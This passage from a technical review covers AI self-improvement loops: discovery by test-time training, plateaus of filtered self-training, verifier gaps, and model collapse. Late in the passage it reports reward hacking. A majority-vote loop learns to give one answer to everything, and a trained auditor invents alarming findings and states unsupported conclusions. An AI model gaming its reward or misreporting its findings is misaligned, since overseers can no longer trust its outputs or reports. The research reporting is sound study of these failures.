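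The number of problems a model solves can also grow exponentially without the model learning any new mathematics. Every addition problem leads to 100 others with one more digit in each number, so a model that has learned to carry can solve exponentially more sums as the numbers get longer. Existing systems that generate conjectures have a similar weakness. STP needs a filter against artificially complicated theorems, and Minimo, an earlier system, produced longer conjectures instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the unproved theorems within a few links of a proved one. A prover scores higher on this measure if its proved theorems are spread out than if they are many versions of the same theorem. Chen and Li also design a conjecturer to increase this score.

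### Open problems with a numerical score

In 1955, the mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. Subtracting every member of B from every member of A gives a list of differences, and the goal is to choose the split so that the most common difference appears as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. For large n, the smallest achievable count is about c × n, and people had shown that c lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

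Nobody knows c exactly, but a computer can lower the upper limit by finding a better way to split the numbers. The split is a step function, a list of numbers that gives the share of A in each part of the range. A short program can calculate the upper limit that any such list proves, so every attempt gets a precise score, even if it doesn't beat the record.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for solutions of this kind by evolving computer programs. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores, puts several of them into a prompt, and has a group of language models propose changes. It then runs the new program, scores the result and adds it to the database. This is similar to evolutionary prompt search, except that programs evolve instead of instructions. Both methods keep the models' weights fixed. People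 still supply the scoring code, a first program and advice on promising approaches. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper limit on Erdős' problem from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

ThetaEvolve simplifies the search and makes training optional. It uses one open model with 8 billion parameters and a database of up to 10,000 programs, and produces 512 new programs per step. When training is on, GRPO updates the model after each step, and a penalty discourages the model from copying programs already in the database.

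Wang and colleagues set a record for packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They raised the sum from AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 to 2.63598, slightly above the result of another evolutionary system. With a better search, the 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve on this problem even without training. But across four problems and two models, runs with training consistently did better than runs without it. A trained model also made faster progress on other problems with its weights frozen, which suggests it had learned something general about improving programs.

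### Training a model on one open problem

TTT-Discover goes further in this direction by training a model solely to find one excellent solution to one problem. The name stands for "test-time training to discover". Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and repeated these steps 50 times:

1. The program picks eight earlier solutions as starting points.
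2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one by reasoning and then writing code.
3. The program runs the code, scores the 512 results and stores them.
4. One training step updates a small set of added weights.

At the end, the program returns the best solution from all 25,600 attempts. A run costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt.

The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what it rewards. Average performance is irrelevant here, since a single record is enough. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

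log E[e^(βR)],

where R is an attempt's score and E is the average over attempts. A small β makes this almost the same as maximising the average score, while a very large β makes only the best attempt count. Each attempt gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)),

and its advantage is w − 1, less a penalty for moving away from the original model. The following example leaves out the penalty and compares this rule with GRPO, using a β of 20:

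| Score of the attempt | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | −1.00 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.57 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.57 |
| 1.1 | +0.72 | +2.15 |

TTT-Discover makes ordinary successes less likely, while GRPO reinforces them almost as strongly as the best one. No fixed β worked well on every task, so TTT-Discover chooses a β for each starting point by limiting how far the weights would shift the model's distribution.

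To choose starting points in step 1, the program gives each stored solution s the value

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score reached so far from that solution, and P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher. T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number for this solution and its descendants, and c sets the size of the second term, which acts as a bonus. A solution with n(s) = 0 gets ten times the bonus of an equally ranked one with n(s) = 9. This keeps the search from spending all its attempts on the current best solution.

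### New records, and what produced them

The next table compares TTT-Discover with earlier records and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The kernel is a low-level program for a graphics chip, and its running time is given in microseconds. The two contests are past programming competitions run by AtCoder, a Japanese company.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
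|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
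| Production-planning contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover set records on five of the six. It missed the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and it did not beat the best human entry on another kernel task.

On Erdős' problem, plain sampling also beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve. The starting model could therefore already find a result that was new to mathematics, using only repeated attempts and a scoring program. Training beat AlphaEvolve by more than twice the margin that sampling did. On the kernel, however, 25,600 independent attempts produced nothing close to the human record.

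Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the kernel task with parts of the method switched off. The table shows the running time of the best kernel from each version, in microseconds:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training on the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training that favours the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

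Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions brought most of the improvement, but it beat the human record only when combined with the new objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, for the same number of attempts, and it reached only 0.380965 on Erdős' problem. That comparison is less fair because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses ran out of space.

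The new solutions mostly combine known techniques. For Erdős' problem, the model wrote a program that mixes gradient descent with random search. Its step function is asymmetric and has 600 pieces, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric with 95 pieces and the best human one had 51. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model used linear programming, as earlier mathematicians had, then found ways to focus on the few constraints that mattered. These records are small numerical improvements rather than new theories, and anyone can verify them with a short calculation.

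The value of a record also depends on what its score measures. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, and the improved method beat existing ones on the benchmark. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the result, warned that better scores in this field may not lead to better biological insight.

The method needs scores that distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is handling problems where an answer is only right or wrong. AlphaProof does this by generating easier variants of a problem, but it uses far more computation.

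### The proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved much more important results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of computer science. Researchers had believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers must take time that grows essentially as n², and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points must take essentially n³. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvement is too small to matter in practice, but many other results depended on the two assumptions. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

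In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem says that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had worked through and understood it. The same month, OpenAI released a Lean-verified disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about the geometry of optimisation problems.

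These proofs show that AI output can go beyond all human data, but they don't show how much of the achievement is due to self-training. The models also learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, and the systems around them may have contributed through long searches, tools and repeated checking. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same problems, tools and number of attempts to versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with their untrained model on Erdős' problem. For proofs from non-public models, only the companies that hold those earlier versions could run this test.

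## Why do the gains level off?

In the Lean experiments, later rounds of expert iteration found fewer and fewer new proofs. On ordinary reasoning tasks, the gains from filtered self-training often level off within three rounds.

### How soon progress stops

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model judge its own solutions. After two or three rounds, selecting solutions by these judgements hardly improved accuracy any more. The largest model levelled off about as quickly as the smallest.

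Loops that use known answers stop almost as soon. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, took three models that had already been through GRPO and collected the training problems that each model failed in all eight attempts. The model saw the answer to each problem and wrote reasoning that led to it. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model continued from this reasoning, and the program gave it fewer of the steps as training went on. Zhong and colleagues ran STaR and ReST-EM on three Qwen2.5 models with school mathematics and medical exam questions. These are the average scores, in per cent:

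| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| EvoCoT, Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
| STaR, average of three models | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| ReST-EM, average of three models | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |

Some of the declines in round 3 could be chance. The EvoCoT average covers six benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems, so one of those problems moves the average by almost 0.6 points. Llama's decline is less likely to be chance, because its score on the much larger GSM8K test fell from 80.5% to 73.3%.

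Zhong and colleagues also ran five rounds with their smallest model on the medical questions. Accuracy rose and then fell under both STaR and ReST-EM.

### Solved problems stop teaching

A model learns less from a problem as it gets better at solving it. An ideal round changes the model's distribution by 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, but by only 0.07 bits if it succeeds 95% of the time. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes problems as useless in current training methods if the model already solves them reliably.

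In their theory of staged schedules, Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee that shows how the gains can level off. A better model produces more correct answers to train on, but a model that is already right half the time can at most double the number of correct answers it produces.

In this theory, the height of the plateau depends partly on how much data the developers use in each round. In the earlier example with 2,500 questions per round, the guaranteed success rate levelled off at about 71%, and it rose only for models that started above about 5%. With 10,000 questions per round, it would level off at about 84%, and models could start as low as 1%.

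### Unsolved problems yield no samples

At the other extreme, a problem with no correct samples drops out of the training set. Zhong and colleagues sampled ten solutions from Qwen2.5-7B for each of about 8,300 medical questions, and for more than 500 questions none was correct. Ten random guesses at a four-option question would all be wrong only about 6% of the time, so the model was probably repeating a wrong answer on most of these questions, and more samples would help little.

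EvoCoT gets past this obstacle by showing the model the answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 55.7% of the MATH training problems after ordinary GRPO and 87.8% after EvoCoT, but Llama3.1-8B stayed at 21.9%. The method fails when a model cannot write a valid argument for the answer it is given. For example, one problem asked how many objects a juggler can juggle after five weeks, starting with three and learning two more each week. In one attempt, Qwen2.5-7B calculated 11 and wrote that the listed answer, 13, was a mistake. In another, it calculated 11 but gave 13 as its final answer. Roughly a tenth of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong answers in the dataset, so the method could not have worked on them.

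### Easy problems supply most of the data

Between these extremes, the filter keeps far more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. Suppose a model samples ten solutions to each problem in a set, and the problems fall into four equal groups with success rates of 95%, 80%, 40% and 5%. The two easiest groups supply about 80% of the correct solutions, and the hardest supplies about 2%. Zhong and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they divided their medical questions into four levels of difficulty.

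Their remedy, HSIR, includes the method described earlier for recovering failed solutions that had passed through the right answer. It also uses the model's internal activity to detect and discard repetitive reasoning. Nearly 70% of the questions without a correct sample had at least one failed solution that the recovery method could try to recover. That share may be high partly because a solution that considers four options in turn often names the right one. In one round on the medical questions, ReST-EM raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 38.1% to 41.6%. Adding the recovered solutions raised it to 44.5%, and the full HSIR method reached 45.3%.

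Rebalancing raised the plateau but did not remove it. After three rounds, HSIR averaged 71.3% across all models and tasks, compared with 69.7% for ReST-EM. HSIR's gains per round were 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7 points, so they shrank as quickly as ReST-EM's.

HSIR also uses outside information, namely an answer key and starting examples from DeepSeek-R1. With both, one round raised the medical score of Qwen2.5-3B by 6.7 points. Replacing the answer key with a majority vote reduced the gain only slightly, to 6.1 points. The starting examples seem to matter more, since the gain fell to 1.5 points when Qwen2.5-3B wrote them itself, guided by three of DeepSeek-R1's.

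### Samples grow alike

A real round of selection keeps only a few samples, so rare correct methods can disappear, even though selection preserves the proportions between correct methods in theory. If a method accounts for 2% of a model's correct solutions to a problem, ten correct samples have an 82% chance of not including it. Training on those samples then makes the other methods more probable.

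Zeng and colleagues measured this loss of diversity over nine rounds with Mistral-7B on MATH. The loop drew 32 solutions per problem and kept those with the right answer. First-attempt accuracy reached 23.0%, compared with 17.0% for a model trained only on the supplied solutions. But the share of distinct equations in the correct solutions fell, and pass@32 ended at 57.2%, below the other model's 60.8%. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in their self-judging loop, where pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k.

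Zeng and colleagues' remedy, B-STaR, adjusts the loop's settings in every round. It gives each problem a "balance score",

min(n′/n\*, 1) × n′/n,

where n is the number of solutions kept, n′ is how many of those are both correct and different from one another, and n\* is a target. With a target of 8, keeping two solutions that are both correct scores 0.25, because there are too few. Keeping 64 solutions of which 16 are correct also scores 0.25, because most are wrong. Keeping ten with eight correct scores 0.8.

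Before each round, the program tests several combinations of temperature and filter threshold on 600 training problems and uses the one with the best average score. The selected temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round, when the model was weak and needed less random sampling, to 1.1 by the fifth, when the samples had become too similar.

B-STaR scored 27.8% on MATH, compared with 23.2% for the same kind of loop with fixed settings, and raised pass@32 from 62.6% to 67.2%. On the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the best alternative on MATH by only one point. The mathematics experiments filtered solutions using known answers and a second network that scores each step. Adding that network had already raised pass@32 from 57.2% to 62.6%, so better filtering improved pass@32 about as much as changing the settings did. The balance score was also levelling off, at 0.678 in the eighth round and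 0.679 in the ninth.

### The generation-verification gap closes

When a model filters its own samples, progress also depends on whether it judges answers better than it produces them. The generation-verification gap measures this. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let w(x, y) be a weight based on the model's own grade for that answer. The weight might be 1 for answers it approves and 0 for the rest. The reweighted model is

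f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) w(x, y) / Σ f(z | x) w(x, z),

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. If J is the average true score over all questions, then

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and approves 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right. The gap between the model's accuracy before and after filtering is 24 points. If training reproduces the kept answers, the model's accuracy rises to 64%. But the mistakes that survive are ones it tends to approve. If it now approves 80% of both its right and wrong answers, filtering no longer changes accuracy, and the gap is zero.

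The gap can be a better guide to self-improvement than the rise in accuracy. In two of Song and colleagues' models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round, because training had also taught the models to put answers in the required format.

To compare models of different strength, Song and colleagues divide each question's gap by the room left for improvement. In the example, this relative gap is 24/60, or 40%. On mathematics, when models reasoned about each solution and then scored it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models make fewer errors, and those errors are harder to spot.

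Some models and tasks start with almost no gap. Besides the trivia and sudoku results described earlier, Song and colleagues found no gap in small models such as Llama-2 7B with nearly every method of asking for a judgement, even though these models solved some of the problems. Qi and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% on truth-teller puzzles, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained almost a third. They estimate that a model needs about 30% accuracy before its judgements are useful, though this estimate comes from one type of puzzle and a few models.

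Very hard problems are the least promising place to look for evidence that a model is better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes a test on 51 competition problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B never solved in 1,024 attempts. The researchers expected to find this gap, but the results met none of the criteria they had fixed in advance. They then claimed a general ceiling for models of up to 72 billion parameters, until a reviewer noticed that their corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer. In corrected tests, the models did react to faulty steps, so they have some ability to detect errors, even though the small model could not use it in the planned test.

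### Predicting where the curve will flatten

If the gap drives improvement but shrinks as the model improves, progress should slow predictably. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) puts this idea into equations.

They measure uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to a set of answers. The solver's uncertainty U_s uses one ordinary sample per question. The verifier's uncertainty U_v uses the best of N samples, which the model picks by discarding those it grades poorly and taking the most probable of the rest, adjusted for length. Training on the selected answers lowers both quantities:

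dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b.

Here t is training time, E is the driving force, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. The force vanishes when the gap falls to b/k. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the solution is

U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α−β)t),

and the final value is

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k).

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.6, the gap between them stops closing at 0.1, and α is three times β. The gap then narrows by 0.3, and the solver's uncertainty falls by 1.5 times that amount, to 0.55. If each round covers half the remaining distance, three rounds deliver seven-eighths of the total gain. Someone who measures the first few rounds can therefore fit the curve and predict the limit.

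In self-training on MATH and GSM8K with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the gap closed at a rate nearly linear in its size, as the equations require. Sun and colleagues also report exponential curves on other models. The theory also predicts that limited help from a better verifier is about equally useful whether it comes early or late, and their experimental results were consistent with this.

The predicted limit is tentative because Sun and colleagues chose equations that describe the curves and did not derive them from how networks learn. An exponential curve with three adjustable numbers can also fit almost any three measurements with shrinking gains. Low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can assign high probability to wrong answers. The fitted coefficients apply to one training method, so the limit can change if the method does.

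### Training with better filters

The simplest way to reopen the gap is to judge solutions more carefully. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers and sampled eight solutions to each. The model then guessed the question from each solution and compared the guess with the real question, checked the solution's facts and logic, and judged whether it was correct. The filter kept only solutions that passed all three checks five times each.

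One round of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another competition. The average gain was 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 when the filter checked only whether each solution was correct. On programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while training on filtered ones improved it. The loop used no answer key, teacher or tools, although Lee and Liang used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the model to keep. They ran only one round, so the result shows that a better filter increases the first gain but leaves open how long the gains would last.

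Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained the verifier itself. A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. They therefore trained a copy of Qwen3-8B that did not see the correct solution to reproduce the feedback of a copy that did. They then resumed training a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under RLVR. This model attempted a problem, revised its solution using the verifier's feedback, and earned a reward if the final answer was right.

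The table shows percentage accuracy on the first attempt, without feedback. The "hardest" problems are those that the original Qwen3-8B failed in all 32 attempts, and the "hard" ones are those it solved less than 20% of the time.

| | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| After RLVR stopped helping | 36.7 | 10.7 |
| After training with the verifier | 47.7 | 14.7 |

The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain. Most of the improvement came from practising revision rather than from the trained verifier. Averaged over both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model gave itself feedback and never saw a reference solution. The reward still used known final answers throughout.

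### A plateau of the method or a limit of the model?

Wu and Raghunathan's model had learned all it could from one training method, but the same network could still improve. Other results in earlier sections suggest the same pattern. On the rewriting puzzles, RFT levelled off while GRPO kept improving, and ByteDance's Lean prover improved further after its developers restarted training from a fresh model.

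Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% on the medical questions after both the second and third rounds of ReST-EM. The network could do better, since the same model reached 74.0% when Zhong and colleagues trained it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for those questions. On school mathematics, ReST-EM scored higher, at 90.0% compared with 87.8% for training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Missing knowledge may explain the difference between the two subjects. EvoCoT suggests that some hard problems require better use of what a model already knows, which self-training can improve, while others require facts that its pretraining never supplied. School mathematics relies on a small set of familiar operations, while a medical question can depend on one fact about a disease or a drug. If the model never learned that fact, its samples are unlikely to contain a sound argument for the right answer, and the information has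 to come from a teacher, a reference text or more training data.

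## When does the loop make a model worse?

A loop that has levelled off wastes computation but leaves the model as good as it was. In other cases, further rounds make the model less accurate or narrow its output until it is no longer useful. Researchers call this collapse, although they haven't agreed on a formal definition. It happens mainly when the loop gets too little outside information, or when the model can satisfy the filter with wrong answers.

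### How unfiltered training loses rare answers

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studies models trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models. A finite sample misses some rare outputs, and a model trained on that sample stops producing them. The next sample comes from a narrower distribution and misses more.

Suppose a model gives each of 50 rare answers 1% of the time, and each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in 100 samples from the previous one. Each rare answer has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from the first sample, and once absent it can never return. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. By then only about eight of the 50 remain. They survived by luck, and on average they are about six times as common as at the start.

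Small errors also add up, as they did in the arithmetic loops. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Its typical error is 0.1. If each new model uses only 100 values generated by the previous one, every round adds another independent error of the same size. The 25th model's typical error is then 0.1 × √25, or 0.5.

This growth depends on discarding the old data. If every model trains on the real measurements and all the generated batches so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data in round t. The squared error is then 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 0.01 × π²/6, so the typical error stays below 0.13. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that limited the damage by accumulating data or mixing in fresh real data, and one in which even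 a small share of synthetic data did harm.

### How good the filter must be

Keeping real data stops errors from growing, but a filter can also make the model better than it was. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate the filter must be. In their theory, a model sorts examples into two classes and is wrong with probability p. The filter keeps right labels at rate φ and wrong ones at rate ψ, and a simple classifier trains on an unlimited number of the kept examples. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

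p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. At the threshold, the filter keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels. A filter that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p\* of 0.75, so it can rescue a model that is wrong 70% of the time. The odds rule for imperfect filters gives the same mixture of kept labels, 56% of them right. Under that rule the trained model copies the mixture, while this classifier learns the majority label, which is why its accuracy jumps so sharply.

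Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that estimates the eigenvalues of a matrix. It came within 1% of the true values on about 20% of new matrices. A second model, trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers, did worse than the first. Training on only the correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. With a filter that kept every correct answer, the second model overtook the first once the filter rejected roughly half of the wrong ones. The two-class formula puts that threshold at about three-quarters. Wrong eigenvalues rarely match one another, which may make them less harmful than wrong labels in a two-class problem.

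The transformer could not have done this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60% of the matrices, but its most probable candidate was within 1% for only 19%.

A stronger model can be a worse filter. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, selecting summaries by Llama-2's own probabilities produced a model that beat the original. Selecting them with Llama-3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tends to pick examples that are easy for it to learn from. The loop also gained information from news articles the original model had not trained on.

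### Drift towards the filter's mistakes

Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds when the filter has a consistent bias. Their model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from a little real data, generates new data from that estimate, and then re-estimates the coefficients from the data the filter accepts. The filter has its own coefficients, θ_c, and accepts any data point close enough to what θ_c predicts.

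Rejecting implausible points reduces the random error left by the small real sample, but it also pulls the estimate towards θ_c. A single round helps if this pull does less harm than the reduction in random error does good, and if enough points pass the filter. Over many rounds, the pull wins. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

average squared distance from θ_c ≤ ρ^(2k) × D₀ + dσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j,

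where D₀ is the average squared distance at the start, ρ is a number below 1, d is the number of coefficients and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The sum runs over the rounds j so far, and n_j is the number of accepted points for each coefficient. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second disappears if n_j keeps growing. The model therefore ends at θ_c, whether or not θ_c is right.

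Suppose that the true value of one coefficient is 10, the filter is centred on 9, and the model starts at 14. If each round halves the distance to 9 and random noise is negligible, the estimates are:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 9.31 | 0.69 |
| After many rounds | 9 | 1 |

The model is best after two rounds and then gets worse, although it still ends closer to the truth than it started. If the filter were centred on 5, the loop would end with an error of 5, and the model would be worse than it was at the start. A stricter filter brings the model to the same end point faster.

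Experiments with images of handwritten digits followed a similar pattern. The researchers trained a generator on 500 real images and used a second network to select the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker filters, the gains stopped early or reversed, and with no filter the images deteriorated badly. The strongest filter had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop passed information from those images to the generator.

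Unfiltered training does not always cause a visible decline. Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news. Without a filter, its score fluctuated around the starting value. When they kept only the summaries closest to human-written ones, the score rose and then levelled off.

### Strictness, randomness and the amount of data

Even an unbiased filter can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a similar linear model with a filter that accepts generated values within δ of the true value. The model adds random noise to its predictions, much as a language model gives more varied answers at a higher temperature.

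Suppose the model predicts 13 for a question whose true answer is 10, and the filter accepts values from 9 to 11. With almost no noise, every sample is close to 13 and gets rejected. The accepted data come from questions the model already answers well, so training changes little. With more noise, some samples land near 10 and can correct the mistake. With too much noise, few samples pass and the new estimate is less reliable. Sheen and Zhou therefore find that a moderate amount of noise works best.

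If the typical noise s is larger than δ, enough samples pass the filter, and training updates the whole model, the error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/s)⁴. Halving δ then cuts that error to about a sixteenth. If every round updates the whole model and the filter is strict enough, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round. But if training updates only some of the parameters, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a very strict filter can increase the total error, because the fixed parameters keep their errors and too few samples pass to average out the effect.

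The loop also needs enough data in its later rounds. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Spend Wisely* that a loop with the same number of samples, n, in every round has at least a one in four chance of ending below the best possible score by at least a constant divided by √n. This holds however many rounds the loop runs, because each update adds random error of about the same size. Under fairly general assumptions, the loop can get arbitrarily close to the best score if n grows from round to round.

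Later rounds need more data because each round shrinks the errors left by earlier rounds, but no round follows the last one to shrink its errors. In a simple case that Yang and colleagues solve exactly, the best schedule multiplies the number of samples by a fixed factor each round. If the factor is 2, a budget of 3,100 samples over five rounds divides into 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Growing schedules also beat constant ones in their experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning. However, the score in their proof is the same one the filter uses, so if the filter is biased, more data would only bring the model closer to the filter's mistakes.

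### When agreement counts as correctness

A filter is most dangerous when the model can change which answers pass without improving them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested a loop that replaces the answer key with the model's own majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then updated the model, and the updated model voted on the next problems.

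Self-training worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems was about double its starting accuracy and matched that of reinforcement learning with true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,400 harder problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved with true answers. Its accuracy on that set peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier sets.

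The reward measured consistency, which at first correlated with correctness. If each problem had its own model, the worst outcome would be a wrong majority answer becoming more common. But all problems share the same weights, so a model can earn the full reward by learning to give one answer to everything. The model did this, and after the collapse it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

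Three changes helped:

- The researchers held out 1% of the DAPO problems with true answers and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- They took the majority votes once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good, so updating the votes had added little besides risk.
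- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes over the data, to a level comparable with training on all the problems with true answers. Choosing the problems by how strongly the votes agreed worked too, and this needs no answer key.

The size of the training set may also matter. When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy levelled off but did not collapse. This is probably because it soon gave the same answer in every attempt at a problem, which left no difference in reward to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes disagree, so training keeps rewarding any shortcut to agreement.

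Separate judges can also be exploited. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation alone, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Scores based on comparing two investigations of the same model were harder to exploit. Training also had to include models with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

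Without a fixed standard, a loop can amplify chance differences between runs. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small exploratory project, had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 by any criteria. Sixty runs began with the same model and prompts, and all ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another wrote that its own draft deserved full marks.

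### How selection spreads unintended traits

A filter also spreads traits it does not test for if they are more common among the samples it accepts. Suppose 30% of a model's answers have a confident tone, and the filter accepts 60% of those answers and 50% of the others. After one ideal round, the share of confident answers is 0.18/0.53, or 34%. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the share reaches 73% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty.

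The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the change in one round:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average of w,

where s measures the trait in a sample, w is the weight that selection gives the sample, and Cov is their covariance. In the example, this is 0.021/0.53, or 4 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation in a simulation of GRPO, with a trait that was correlated with good actions but absent from the reward. The equation tracked the trait closely over repeated updates. When no action showed the trait, selection could not increase it.

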